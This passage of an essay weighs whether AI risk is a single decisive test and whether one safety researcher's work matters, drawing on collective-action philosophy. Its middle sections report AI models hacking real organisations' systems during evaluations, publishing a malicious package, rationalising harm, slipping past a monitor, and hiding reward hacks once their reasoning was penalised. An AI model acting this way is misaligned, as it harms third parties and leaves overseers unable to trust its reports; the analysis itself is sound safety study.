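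Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if alignment methods carried over perfectly to more powerful systems. A weak system whose goals differ slightly from humanity's does mostly helpful things. A system with the same small difference that could take over might be able to satisfy its goals better without people. The developers' methods would have worked equally well on both systems, but the result would be good enough only for the weak one. Whether small errors become this dangerous in powerful systems is a separate question from whether anyone can test for them, and MIRI's wider case depends on both.

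### Practice and the real attempt

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier thinks that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Barak's opponents would not go that far. In her view, the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance relies on a hidden assumption that today's systems are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it.

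Collier finds that assumption hard to reconcile with recent history. AI has improved fairly predictably, and it has spent a long time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once expected it to cross in almost no time. Most safety researchers study present systems because they expect future ones to resemble them. Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on a sudden leap. She disagrees because, without such a leap, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

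Max Harms, who also works on alignment, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that having useful experience is different from having several attempts. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft, and everything they learned from earlier missions is relevant, but they get only one attempt because a miss would kill everyone.

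Harms agrees that practice on weaker AI will help, and he wants development to go slowly to allow more of it. He compares the hopeful view to a computer game in which the player fights weak enemies to prepare for the final one. But developers who practise this way learn from failures at related and probably easier tasks. If a weaker system tried to take over and failed, they might learn something useful, but they would still have no experience with a system that could succeed.

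The asteroid example shows that Collier can't infer from continuous progress that there will be several attempts, but it is a weaker objection to her doubt that failure is certain. A pilot's first flight with passengers is also a single occasion on which a mistake could be fatal, yet it is fairly safe because the pilot has trained in a simulator that resembles the real aircraft in the ways that matter. The risk of having only one attempt therefore depends on how good the practice was.

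The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether lessons from survivable failures apply to fatal ones. One commenter on Barak's reply agreed that the two situations differ but thought they might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another answered that the difference is obviously important, because a system confident of winning has a reason to attack that a weaker one lacks. Harms thinks the first dangerous system might also be the first to put serious effort into scheming, because weaker systems would gain nothing from it, but he finds this hard to predict.

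Whether AI safety comes down to one decisive test may depend on the kind of failure. A reckless system will take dangerous shortcuts whether or not it could take over the world, so developers can see the problem early and check whether their fixes still work on the next model. But a system that would seize power if it had a good enough chance may look harmless until it has one. Barak's reasons for optimism are strong for recklessness but much weaker for a hidden willingness to seize power.

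### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during tests. It added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

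In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a real security company's database. Throughout its written reasoning, the model described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

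To see whether the model believed this, Anthropic reran it from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

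Anthropic blames recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide what the models had done, no coordination between systems, and no goal beyond finishing the exercise.

These incidents, which Anthropic calls "valuable warning shots", are close to what Barak predicted. AI systems caused real but limited harm, people noticed, and the company changed its methods. Anthropic added tests and monitors, and says the new monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that a likely contributing cause was its decision to leave some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training. It did this partly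 because employees found the resulting version more usable, and now considers it a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares could point to how poorly the existing safeguards worked. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company did not find one of the January incidents until August. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, based on the models' stated beliefs, but it later withdrew that explanation.

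One monitoring system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the incident as if nothing real were at stake. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, but it found weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote did not always match its internal state. A system that tried to fool the monitor might be considerably better at avoiding detection.

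The results for the newer models also raise the mock-dictator problem. Those models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. A better configuration would not remove the difficulty, because some tests connect models to the internet on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute did so in a separate test, and Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

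The incidents happened on real systems, so they are better evidence about recklessness than any simulation. They are much weaker evidence about hidden ambition, because none of these models had a realistic chance to take over the world and nobody could see what they would do with one.

### A misleading improvement

Warnings help only if developers fix the underlying problem. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming doubted that developers would do this by default. Companies have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they can see, whether or not they have fixed its cause. Observed misbehaviour would then fall towards zero, which would look like progress.

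A mistake at Google gives a small example. AI models sometimes get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how their work is graded, which is called *reward hacking*. A model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

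The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that over the course of training, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, but features of its solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably made the model mention hacking less.

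Someone who watched only the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

This fits poorly with Barak's view, which requires visible failures to rise and fall with real ones. Here they moved in opposite directions, although neither the people involved nor the model had set out to hide anything. But Google found and measured the problem in a small training run that was not part of any released model, and uses it to explain why developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers can apply that lesson to much stronger systems. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end of the run.

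The finding bears on a disagreement among Barak's commenters about what evidence should reassure people. One wanted current models to score close to zero on tests of harmful behaviour before companies built anything stronger. Another warned against trying to drive the score to zero, because researchers with that goal will treat any drop as progress. Google's experience seems to support the warning. A low score is reassuring only if developers have not trained the model to avoid the signs that the test detects.

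### Many releases and one threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy already includes many deployments. Competing companies climb a ladder in the dark, and each rung brings five times as much money as the one below. The top rung explodes and kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung that is. Barak says experience with AI so far does not fit this picture, because he expects growing harm on the lower rungs. If he is right, the companies will get warnings as they climb, but the top rung will still be just as deadly.

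The threshold may be blurred. One system might have a 10% chance of taking over if it tried, and the next a 40% chance. Control might also pass to many systems at once, or accumulating damage of the kind Kasirzadeh describes might first weaken society. There could still be a point after which people can no longer correct a failure, even if nobody could say exactly when it came.

The danger would also continue after developers had aligned the first system capable of taking over. One commenter imagines that a company aligns such a system, A1, and that a smarter one, B2, follows a year later, and then C3. The methods that worked on A1 might fail on B2, and a single failure would undo every earlier success. In that case humanity would face a series of decisive tests, and the risks would add up. "One shot" would be an accurate description only if the first aligned systems could prevent or contain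 every later failure.

The two positions conflict less than the argument suggests. Barak accepts that AI could eventually become powerful enough to cause extinction, and Harms says he doubts anyone believes there will be no warning signs. A person can, without contradiction, expect hundreds of ordinary releases, useful lessons from many of them, and a point beyond which one mistake is fatal.

It is still uncertain how much the work done before that point will help after it. The researcher who tests models for deception might find nothing, either because a model is honest or because it hides its intentions well. She can improve her test by trying it on a model she knows is bad. Anthropic did something similar when it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to hack its rewards. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had made on Hugging Face, which hosts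 AI models and data, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. The test can evidently detect a model that is willing to attack and does not conceal it. To find out whether it would also detect a schemer, she would need to try it on a model doing its best to pass.

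## Can one contribution matter if the outcome is pass or fail?

If the pass-or-fail picture of AI risk is right, the researcher who tests models for deception has good reason to doubt that her work makes a difference. Suppose 10,000 people contribute, including her. If survival takes the work of 7,000, humanity survives with or without her, and if it takes 12,000, humanity is lost either way. Her work decides the result only if survival takes exactly 10,000 people, and she has no particular reason to believe that it does.

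Every other contributor can reason the same way, and will nearly always be right. Even if their joint work saves the world, it will probably have involved more people than it needed, so each of them could truthfully say afterwards that the world would have survived without her help.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects giving each person an equal share of the credit for a joint result. A person's share has no particular connection to what her own act changes. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. With equal shares, each person is credited with five lives, so the fifth person appears to do better by staying with the group than by leaving to save one stranger who will otherwise die. But the group would have saved all 25 people without her, so if she stays, one more person dies than if she leaves.

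### The butcher's crate of chickens

Kagan's own answer relies on chance. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, so that one purchase in 25 triggers an order and the other 24 have no effect. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one factory-farmed chicken's suffering, which Kagan assumes is greater than what a diner gains by eating the chicken. The size of the crate makes no difference, because if the butcher orders *T* chickens after every *T* sales, the expected harm is 1/*T* × *T*, which is still one chicken's suffering.

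Kagan goes on to correct this description. If the shop sells exactly 25 chickens in a day, all 25 customers made a difference, not just the last one, who triggered the order. If any of them had stayed away, the total would have been 24 and the butcher would not have ordered a crate. If the shop sells 67, none of the customers made a difference, because the butcher would have ordered the same two crates after selling 66. Even the customer who bought the 50th chicken made no difference, because without her the next customer would have triggered the order. A shopper's purchase matters if the day's total is a multiple of 25, and without special information she should put the chance of that at 1 in 25.

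Kagan admits an exception. If a reliable caller told a shopper that the trigger was 25 and that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, she would know that her purchase did no harm, and his argument would give her no reason to avoid it. So his answer works only for people who don't know where they stand relative to the threshold.

### One chance in 100,000

In the 10,000-person model, the *n*th contributor lowers the risk of catastrophe by *r*(*n* − 1) − *r*(*n*). When we add up these effects for everyone, all the terms in the middle cancel:

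[*r*(0) − *r*(1)] + [*r*(1) − *r*(2)] + … + [*r*(9,999) − *r*(10,000)] = *r*(0) − *r*(10,000) = 10 percentage points

The average effect is 10 percentage points divided by 10,000, or one chance in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the average contributor saves 80,000 lives in expectation (8 billion ÷ 100,000). Over a 40-year career, that is 2,000 lives a year, not counting people born later.

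The average reduction in risk per person is the same whatever shape the curve has. But if one of 10,000 interchangeable contributors drops out, the risk rises by *r*(9,999) − *r*(10,000). This increase is one in 100,000 only if we assume that each additional person lowers the risk by the same amount. Slack or an uneven threshold can move a given person's chance of making the difference far above or below that figure.

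The researcher also shouldn't expect to save 80,000 lives, even though that is the expected value of her work. Her whole career has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) draws the same distinction for shoppers, whose purchases mostly change nothing even if their expected effect is large.

### Two ways to lower a risk

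The claim that her work "lowers the risk" by one in 100,000 could mean that there is a hidden threshold. On this reading, the amount of work needed for survival is already fixed, and the percentages only describe people's uncertainty about it. The table groups 100,000 equally likely cases by the number of contributors needed.

| Contributors needed | Number of cases | Result if all 10,000 contribute | Result if one stays at home |
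|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | Survival | Survival |
| 1 to 9,999 | 9,999 | Survival | Survival |
| Exactly 10,000 | 1 | Survival | Catastrophe |
| More than 10,000 | 10,000 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

In 9,999 of these cases, the field would have saved the world without any one of its members. In one case it needed them all, just as all 25 customers mattered when the butcher sold exactly 25 chickens. The researcher will therefore almost certainly not change the result, as the objection says. But that is a poor reason not to do the work, because she cannot tell which case she is in, and in one of them 8 billion lives depend on her.

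The same claim could mean that her work changes the objective chance of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a widely used AI system contains a flaw that will cause catastrophe unless somebody finds it, and that finding it is a matter of luck. If each researcher independently has about a 1 in 14,400 chance of finding it, then 10,000 researchers together have about a 50% chance, and the risk falls to about 10%. The first researcher lowers the risk by about 1 in 72,000, and the last by about 1 in 144,000, because somebody else may already have found the flaw.

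On this reading, each contributor improves humanity's odds, including those who never find anything, so it is false that most of them leave everything as it was. Kagan mentions a related case in a footnote, where each person has a fixed chance of triggering the result regardless of what others do. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) quotes Nefsky's doubt that such cases raise the problem of collective harm at all. One can still object that the final outcome will probably be the same with or without the researcher, but then the expected-value reply applies again.

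The uncertainty in AI safety probably comes from both unknown facts and chance. Training may fix a model's goals before anyone tests it, while a useful discovery may depend on who happens to try the right experiment. The researcher doesn't need to know how much comes from each, because a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe has the same expected value either way.

### How far away is the threshold?

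Many people know more about their situation than the shopper at the butcher's counter does. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, gives the example of Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one.

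By Kagan's reasoning, a customer should have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more T-shirts, which averages out to one extra T-shirt. Her real chance is far smaller, because her purchase makes a difference only if sales total exactly 18,001, and sales have never come within 2,000 of that. Budolfson thinks actual supply chains often work like this. For example, unsold meat goes into dog food, and some ranchers respond to a bad market by feeding their cattle less instead of keeping fewer of them. He concludes that a person's chance of tipping the outcome depends mainly on how far away the tipping point is likely to be.

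Elections show how large the effect of distance can be. According to Nye's *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, an American voter has on average about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election. For a voter in Wyoming, the chance is 1 in 30 billion, which is 500 times smaller.

The same can happen in the model. Suppose the risk falls from 20% to 10% entirely between the 2,000th and 3,000th contributors. The field then has 7,000 people to spare, and the researcher adds nothing. If the risk instead falls in equal steps over the last 100 contributors, her chance of being decisive is one in 1,000, which is worth 8 million lives in expectation.

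Isaacs and colleagues accept that Kagan's formula is wrong in general but defend his conclusion about chickens. They cite an economic estimate which implies that farms would raise about 760,000 more chickens if Americans bought a million more. If the purchases are added one at a time, their effects sum to that total, so each purchase adds about 0.76 chickens on average, and the effects cannot all be negligible. One shopper's effect could be negligible only if her purchase mattered much less than most of the others would, and shoppers seldom have reason to think that.

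They add that nobody knows total chicken sales to within a few million. Even if production rises only in large jumps, a shopper doesn't know how near the next jump is, so her expected effect is closer to the average. Assuming one plausible amount of uncertainty, they calculate that buying a chicken causes at least 0.68 more chickens to suffer. This holds even if some information about purchases is lost along the supply chain. If only one purchase in a hundred affected the farm, a million purchases would also have a hundredth of the effect, which the market evidence rules out.

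We have no evidence of this kind for safety work, because nobody has observed the risk of catastrophe falling as the field grew. We therefore have to assume the joint effect in the model, whereas Isaacs and colleagues could look theirs up. Their point about uncertainty, though, is stronger for AI than for chickens. Richard has years of sales records, but nobody has a record of how much work it takes to survive superintelligence, so the researcher has less reason than Richard's customer to believe that the threshold is far away.

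Some people do believe it is far away. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares might think that 10,000 researchers using present methods have almost no chance of success. But that would be an objection to the whole field's work, not to the small size of one researcher's share. The essay *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes this argument about buffers like Richard's. If a group's extra effort is also too small to get past the buffer, the group has as little reason to act as any of its members. In that situation, the researcher and her colleagues would need a different plan, such as developing better methods or slowing AI development.

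### When someone else would do the work

A person can also fail to make a difference even when her work is important and the threshold is close. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who thinks nobody should develop chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. He knows that another chemist will do equivalent work if he refuses. The job may have a large effect on the weapons programme, but someone will do it whether or not he accepts. This is *pre-emption*, where an act makes no difference because something else would have produced the same result.

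Expected value does not help here, because George's chance of making a difference is zero, not merely small. If he were unsure that anyone would replace him, refusing might do a little good. But Venkatesh points out that a replacement might pursue more dangerous research than George would, so the possible good and harm could cancel out.

The researcher may be in George's position, except that her work is useful. The model compares 10,000 contributors with 9,999, but if her employer would otherwise have hired an equally good applicant, there are 10,000 either way. With a 75% chance of such a replacement, her expected effect falls to a quarter of the original figure, or one in 400,000, which is 20,000 lives.

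This calculation leaves out what the other applicant does after she gets the job. If he does equally useful safety work elsewhere, the field has gained a person. If he leaves for an unrelated career, she has only taken his place. Pre-emption is therefore a serious worry when the field is short of jobs, but much less so when it is short of capable people. She also adds something if she does the job better than he would have.

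Pre-emption applies to both pass-or-fail and graded outcomes, because a person who merely replaces an equally good colleague makes no difference to either.

### Is one in 100,000 too small to count?

Pascal's Mugging, like the St Petersburg game, makes expected-value reasoning look absurd. A stranger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return for a little money. He is almost certainly lying, but someone who decides by multiplying the prize's value by its probability may have to pay him. One way to avoid this is *probability discounting*, which treats small enough probabilities as zero. Kosonen asks whether it would also let people ignore existential risk.

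In her example, a donor called Shivani has $10,000. She could give it to a malaria charity and save about two lives, or to AI safety and lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. The catastrophe could happen whether or not she donates to AI safety, happen only if she doesn't, or not happen either way. If she treats the second possibility as too unlikely to count, a donation to AI safety achieves nothing and she should give to the malaria charity.

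The researcher's one chance in 100,000 is 100,000 times as large as Shivani's, but it may still be small enough to ignore. An online *Summary* of this argument lists two historical thresholds. Buffon suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. Condorcet's threshold was 1 in 144,768. We would ignore the researcher's chance under Buffon's threshold but count it in full under Condorcet's.

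Kosonen finds other faults in the rule. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and Shivani could treat each one as a separate possibility. All of them might then fall below her threshold, even if her total chance of preventing a catastrophe were high.

Sorting the possibilities by how good they are doesn't solve the problem. A hypothetical space programme has a 3% chance of extending humanity's survival from the billion years left on Earth to two billion, and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. A rival programme is the same except that, in half of the five-billion-year cases, humanity survives for only two billion years. The rival is plainly worse. But someone who ignores any chance of 2% or less disregards the five-billion-year outcomes of both programmes and prefers the rival, because its chance of two billion years is 4% instead of 3%.

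Her most important objection is that a group can bring about a disaster if each member ignores tiny chances. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and a million separate defence systems could each try to stop it at a small cost. Each has an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of success, so if all of them try, there is a 99.3% chance that the asteroid will be stopped. But if every operator treats 1 in 200,000 as zero, none will think a launch is worth the cost, and the asteroid will hit.

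Derek Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but the group does worse by them. The 10,000 contributors would face one too. If each of them ignored a one-in-100,000 chance, nobody would work on AI safety, and the risk would stay at 20%.

Kosonen replies that people who discount small probabilities must consider what the group can do. They could lower their threshold until such dilemmas disappear, or add up everyone's chances and discount only if the total is negligible. In the model, the group's chance of preventing a catastrophe is 10%, well above both historical thresholds.

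By her own estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. This assumes that the risk is 0.1% over the next hundred years and that the money removes a hundredth of it. She calls the estimate conservative, but it is a tenth of Buffon's threshold, so someone who used his figure could ignore the effect of the whole billion dollars.

It is also unclear which group to consider. Kosonen imagines asteroids heading for many inhabited planets, each with one defence system that will probably fail. If every planet tries, at least one will probably survive, but if every planet considers only its own chance and discounts it, none will. To avoid this, people on Earth would have to consider the choices of aliens they will never meet, with no idea how many face such choices. It is also uncertain whether other agents must actually make the effort or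 need only have the same choice.

A commenter on the *Summary* raises a more basic doubt about why someone who cares only about how well people's lives go should consider what the group could do, when she can't choose for the others. One possible answer is that she should follow the rules that would be best if everyone accepted them. Another comes from evidential decision theory, in which people should treat their own choices as evidence of what others like them will choose. The commenter finds the first answer unconvincing and thinks the second makes enough difference only if there are vast numbers of similar decision-makers elsewhere in the universe.

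Kosonen thinks she does not have to settle whether people should consider the group's chance. If they should, probability discounting gives them no excuse to ignore AI risk. If they should not, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid, which is a good reason to reject it. A defender of discounting could still say that each operator chose correctly, but would have to accept that a million people who all wanted to stop the asteroid, and together almost certainly could have, would let it hit because each was following the rule.

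### Wanting to be the one who helps

The researcher might accept all of this and still prefer a job in which she could be sure of helping somebody. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, ask whether such a preference is benevolent, by which they mean wanting the world to be better, whoever makes it so. In one of their cases, a woman sees a child drowning in a pond and jumps in before a more capable rescuer can. She does this partly for herself, because she wants to be the one who does good.

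In a less obvious case, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She believes that spending it on preventing human extinction would do the most good in expectation, but the chance that her money would make the difference is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. She gives it to a health charity instead, because she doesn't want to risk achieving nothing. Greaves and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion. Someone who worried about risks to the world, rather than the risk of wasting their own gift, might be more inclined to spend the money on preventing extinction.

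They use a coin toss to show how the two concerns conflict. The numbers below stand for how good the world will be, and the 1 in the last cell is the small bonus.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A improves the world by 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Option B changes nothing on heads and improves the world by 21 on tails. Someone who is averse enough to making no difference will choose A. But A gives the world an even chance of ending at 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of ending at 10 or 21, so anyone who cared only about how good the world was would choose B.

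The conflict is sharper when several people share this aversion. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. If each wants to avoid achieving nothing, both choose safe projects, and together they save four lives but do some harm. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm. Research can be like this when two teams try different methods and only one method can work.

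A person may want a meaningful life and think hers will be more meaningful if she helps people herself. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether that can justify such a preference, but their argument implies that Evie cannot defend her choice as pure benevolence, given what she believes about the two charities. The same goes for a researcher who leaves AI safety only because she will probably never be the decisive person. Her reason is about her own part in the result, and humanity's chance of survival is no worse because 9,999 other people contributed to it.

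### When the work would be futile

If AI risk is pass or fail, any one contributor will probably turn out not to have been needed. That alone doesn't make her work futile, because the stakes are large enough to make up for the small chance that her work decides the outcome. It would be futile only if something else were also true, for example that the result was already certain, that she knew the threshold was far away, or that somebody else was ready to do the same work equally well.

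In a case of Nefsky's, two starving hikers need food from a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has only a quarter. The bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter cannot buy a fourth. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, use this case to argue that people's reasons to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefits. The third passer-by knows the price and can see that his quarter will achieve nothing, but nobody knows how much safety work is needed for survival.

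Their principle also applies to choices between useful projects. If ten other teams were already running the researcher's test, and nobody was checking whether it worked on a model trained to hide its intentions, she would have a good reason to change projects, though not to leave the field.

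## Can one contribution matter if losses come in degrees?

The researcher might decide that a one-in-100,000 chance of saving the world is not for her, and look for a problem on which she can be fairly sure of achieving something small. Michael St Jules raised this possibility in an online discussion in March 2025. He asked whether one person is more likely to prevent extinction or to change what the future is like if humanity survives. He had in mind people who ignore very small probabilities, or who dislike the risk of making no difference, and he thought they might do better to work on what the future is like. His reasoning has four premises:

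1. Humanity either goes extinct or survives, and one person is very unlikely to make the difference.
2. The values that future agents hold could fall anywhere on a continuum, even if something locks them in.
3. One person is more likely to cause a small change in those values than to prevent extinction.
4. A small change would still have an astronomical effect if it lasted into the far future.

If all of this is true, people who ignore tiny probabilities can still hope to do an enormous amount of good. But a continuum of possible losses doesn't show that one person can change where we end up on it. A heavy wardrobe could stand anywhere along a wall, but a gentle push won't move it at all, because the push is too weak to overcome friction.

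Climate change is a useful test case because its harm clearly comes in degrees, and philosophers have argued for years about whether one person's emissions cause any of that harm.

### The harm from one person's emissions

In 2011, the philosopher John Nolt estimated how much harm an average American does by emitting greenhouse gases over a lifetime. As Kawall (2011) explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, Nolt supposed that climate change would kill or seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years, and that an American born in 1960 would emit about one two-billionth of the gases responsible. Her share of the harm would then be one person killed or seriously harmed. Nolt thought the number of victims could be higher, and *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* gives his result as one or two people for 1,840 tonnes of emissions.

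Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, objects that Nolt never argues for one of his main assumptions, that the emissions of people now alive will kill or seriously harm 4% of the world's population. Cullity starts from an estimate that climate change killed 300,000 people in 2010. He scales this up to 540,000 deaths a year for a world 1.8°C warmer than before industrialisation, which gives 540 million deaths over a thousand years. One person's share, a two-billionth, is about a quarter of a death. The same method gives 290 cases of serious harm, such as needing emergency aid. He expects both figures to be too low.

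Nolt and Cullity each calculate a total and divide it into shares. The economist R. Daniel Bressler instead estimates the effect of one more tonne of emissions. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates that adding an average American's lifetime emissions to the air in 2020 would cause 0.29 extra deaths by 2100. The uncertainty is large, and the low estimate is below zero.

Bressler's curve of deaths against temperature gets steeper as the world warms. A million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause about five deaths in the late 2040s, when the world is 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, and about 40 in the late 2090s, when it is 4°C warmer. If governments held warming to 2.4°C, the deaths caused by the American's emissions would fall from 0.29 to about 0.14. So cutting one person's emissions prevents about half as many deaths if everyone else cuts theirs too. The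 value of one person's AI safety work could also depend on how much others do. Even if losses fall smoothly as effort increases, the value of one more contributor depends on how steep the curve is at the current level of effort, and an average over the whole curve may be a poor guide to it.

Kawall raises a different objection, in which an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the same dose among two billion people. Dividing it would harm few people, if any. Yet by reasoning like Nolt's, the two choices should be equally bad, because one two-billionth of two billion deaths is one death. Kawall thinks a person's emissions are more like the diluted poison.

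The analogy leaves out other people's contributions, as Kawall partly admits in a note. A two-billionth of a dose is harmless to people who receive nothing more. But if two billion poisoners each divided a dose this way, all two billion victims would receive a full dose and die. The poisoners could not all truthfully say they had done nothing. The objection therefore doesn't refute Nolt's average, but the average doesn't measure what any single poisoner changed.

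### A Sunday drive

The philosopher John Broome argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do *expected* harm. In a summary of his work, *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024), he estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of about half a year if the world responds fairly strongly to climate change, and six or seven years if it responds very weakly.

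Broome also applies the argument to a single drive for fun. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, sets it out step by step. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance now can completely change the weather a few decades later. If you go for a drive on Sunday, typhoons will form at different times and places, and cholera will break out among different people. Some people will live because of your drive, and others will die because of it. Broome thinks the drive is certain to do either good or harm. The chances of each are about equal, but carbon makes dangerous weather more common overall, so harm is slightly more likely. He measures the expected harm by the social cost of carbon, economists' estimate of the damage from one more tonne.

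Bakshi thinks this argument proves too much. Breathing also disturbs the air, so by the same reasoning people ought to skip a breath whenever they safely can. Staying at home changes the future weather too, so it seems the driver does wrong whether she goes out or not. And if she pays somebody to remove as much carbon as she emitted, the typhoons her drive caused will still form.

Broome can answer these objections by distinguishing the effect of disturbing the air from the effect of adding carbon. Any movement of air may lead to a typhoon or prevent one, and without added carbon there is no reason to expect one more than the other. Driving adds carbon, staying at home adds less, and breathing only returns carbon that plants recently took from the air. Removing as much carbon as the drive added does not restore the old weather, but it brings the expected harm back to roughly zero. Bakshi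 says Broome cannot appeal to the carbon cycle because only expected harm matters in Broome's argument, but the carbon cycle determines the expected harm.

Bakshi's other objection is harder to answer. One leading model calculates the social cost of carbon by simulating the damage from an extra billion tonnes of carbon in the air and dividing by a billion. Someone who thinks that a billion tonnes do harm but a single drive does none will not accept the division. Broome replies that "only zeros add up to zero", so if the billion tonnes do harm, the separate tonnes can't all be harmless. The same reasoning gave the average of one in 100,000 for the safety researchers, and it is sound as long as each tonne has some definite effect, however small.

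Cullity considers three ways harm might depend on emissions. It might rise smoothly, with each molecule doing a tiny amount of harm, but he says this is plainly false, since a death can't be partial and warming brings more storms as well as stronger ones. Harm might instead rise in steps, with most emissions doing nothing and a few setting off a storm or an epidemic. Or it might fluctuate unpredictably, as Broome believes. Nobody knows which of the last two is right, but Cullity thinks the answer hardly matters morally, because the expected harm is the same, and a person who dumps toxic waste near a town acts wrongly even if it probably won't reach the water supply.

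It does matter to the people St Jules had in mind, who hoped that a graded problem would let them be confident of doing a little good. If climate harm rises in steps, a driver who stays at home will probably achieve nothing. If the atmosphere is as chaotic as Broome says, she will certainly change who lives and who dies, but the change is only slightly more likely to be for the better than for the worse. In both cases, only the *expected* harm falls smoothly as people drive less.

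### The harmless torturers

Suppose the response were smooth, so that each contribution had its own tiny effect. *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez, 2014) quotes a case Parfit invented to show how strange this can be. At first, each of a thousand torturers inflicts severe pain on one victim. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand victims' machines by one notch. The victims end up in the same agony as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, so each can say that nobody would feel the difference if he stopped.

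Kagan thinks that cases like this must contain a threshold. If none of the thousand notches made the victim worse off, the victim would be no worse off after the last notch than before the first, which is absurd. So some notches must make a difference, and each torturer risks turning one of them.

Nefsky disagrees, because the boundaries between states like mild pain and severe pain may be vague. One grain of sand never seems to turn a scattering into a heap, but enough grains make a heap. Pain might similarly become severe without any single increase making it severe. If she is right, Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, can say that some acts have no chance of making a morally relevant difference, so the expected difference from those acts is zero. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Nefsky exposes serious weaknesses in Kagan's argument but doesn't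 show that his conclusion is false. Some philosophers believe that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, and on that view a single grain does turn the scattering into a heap.

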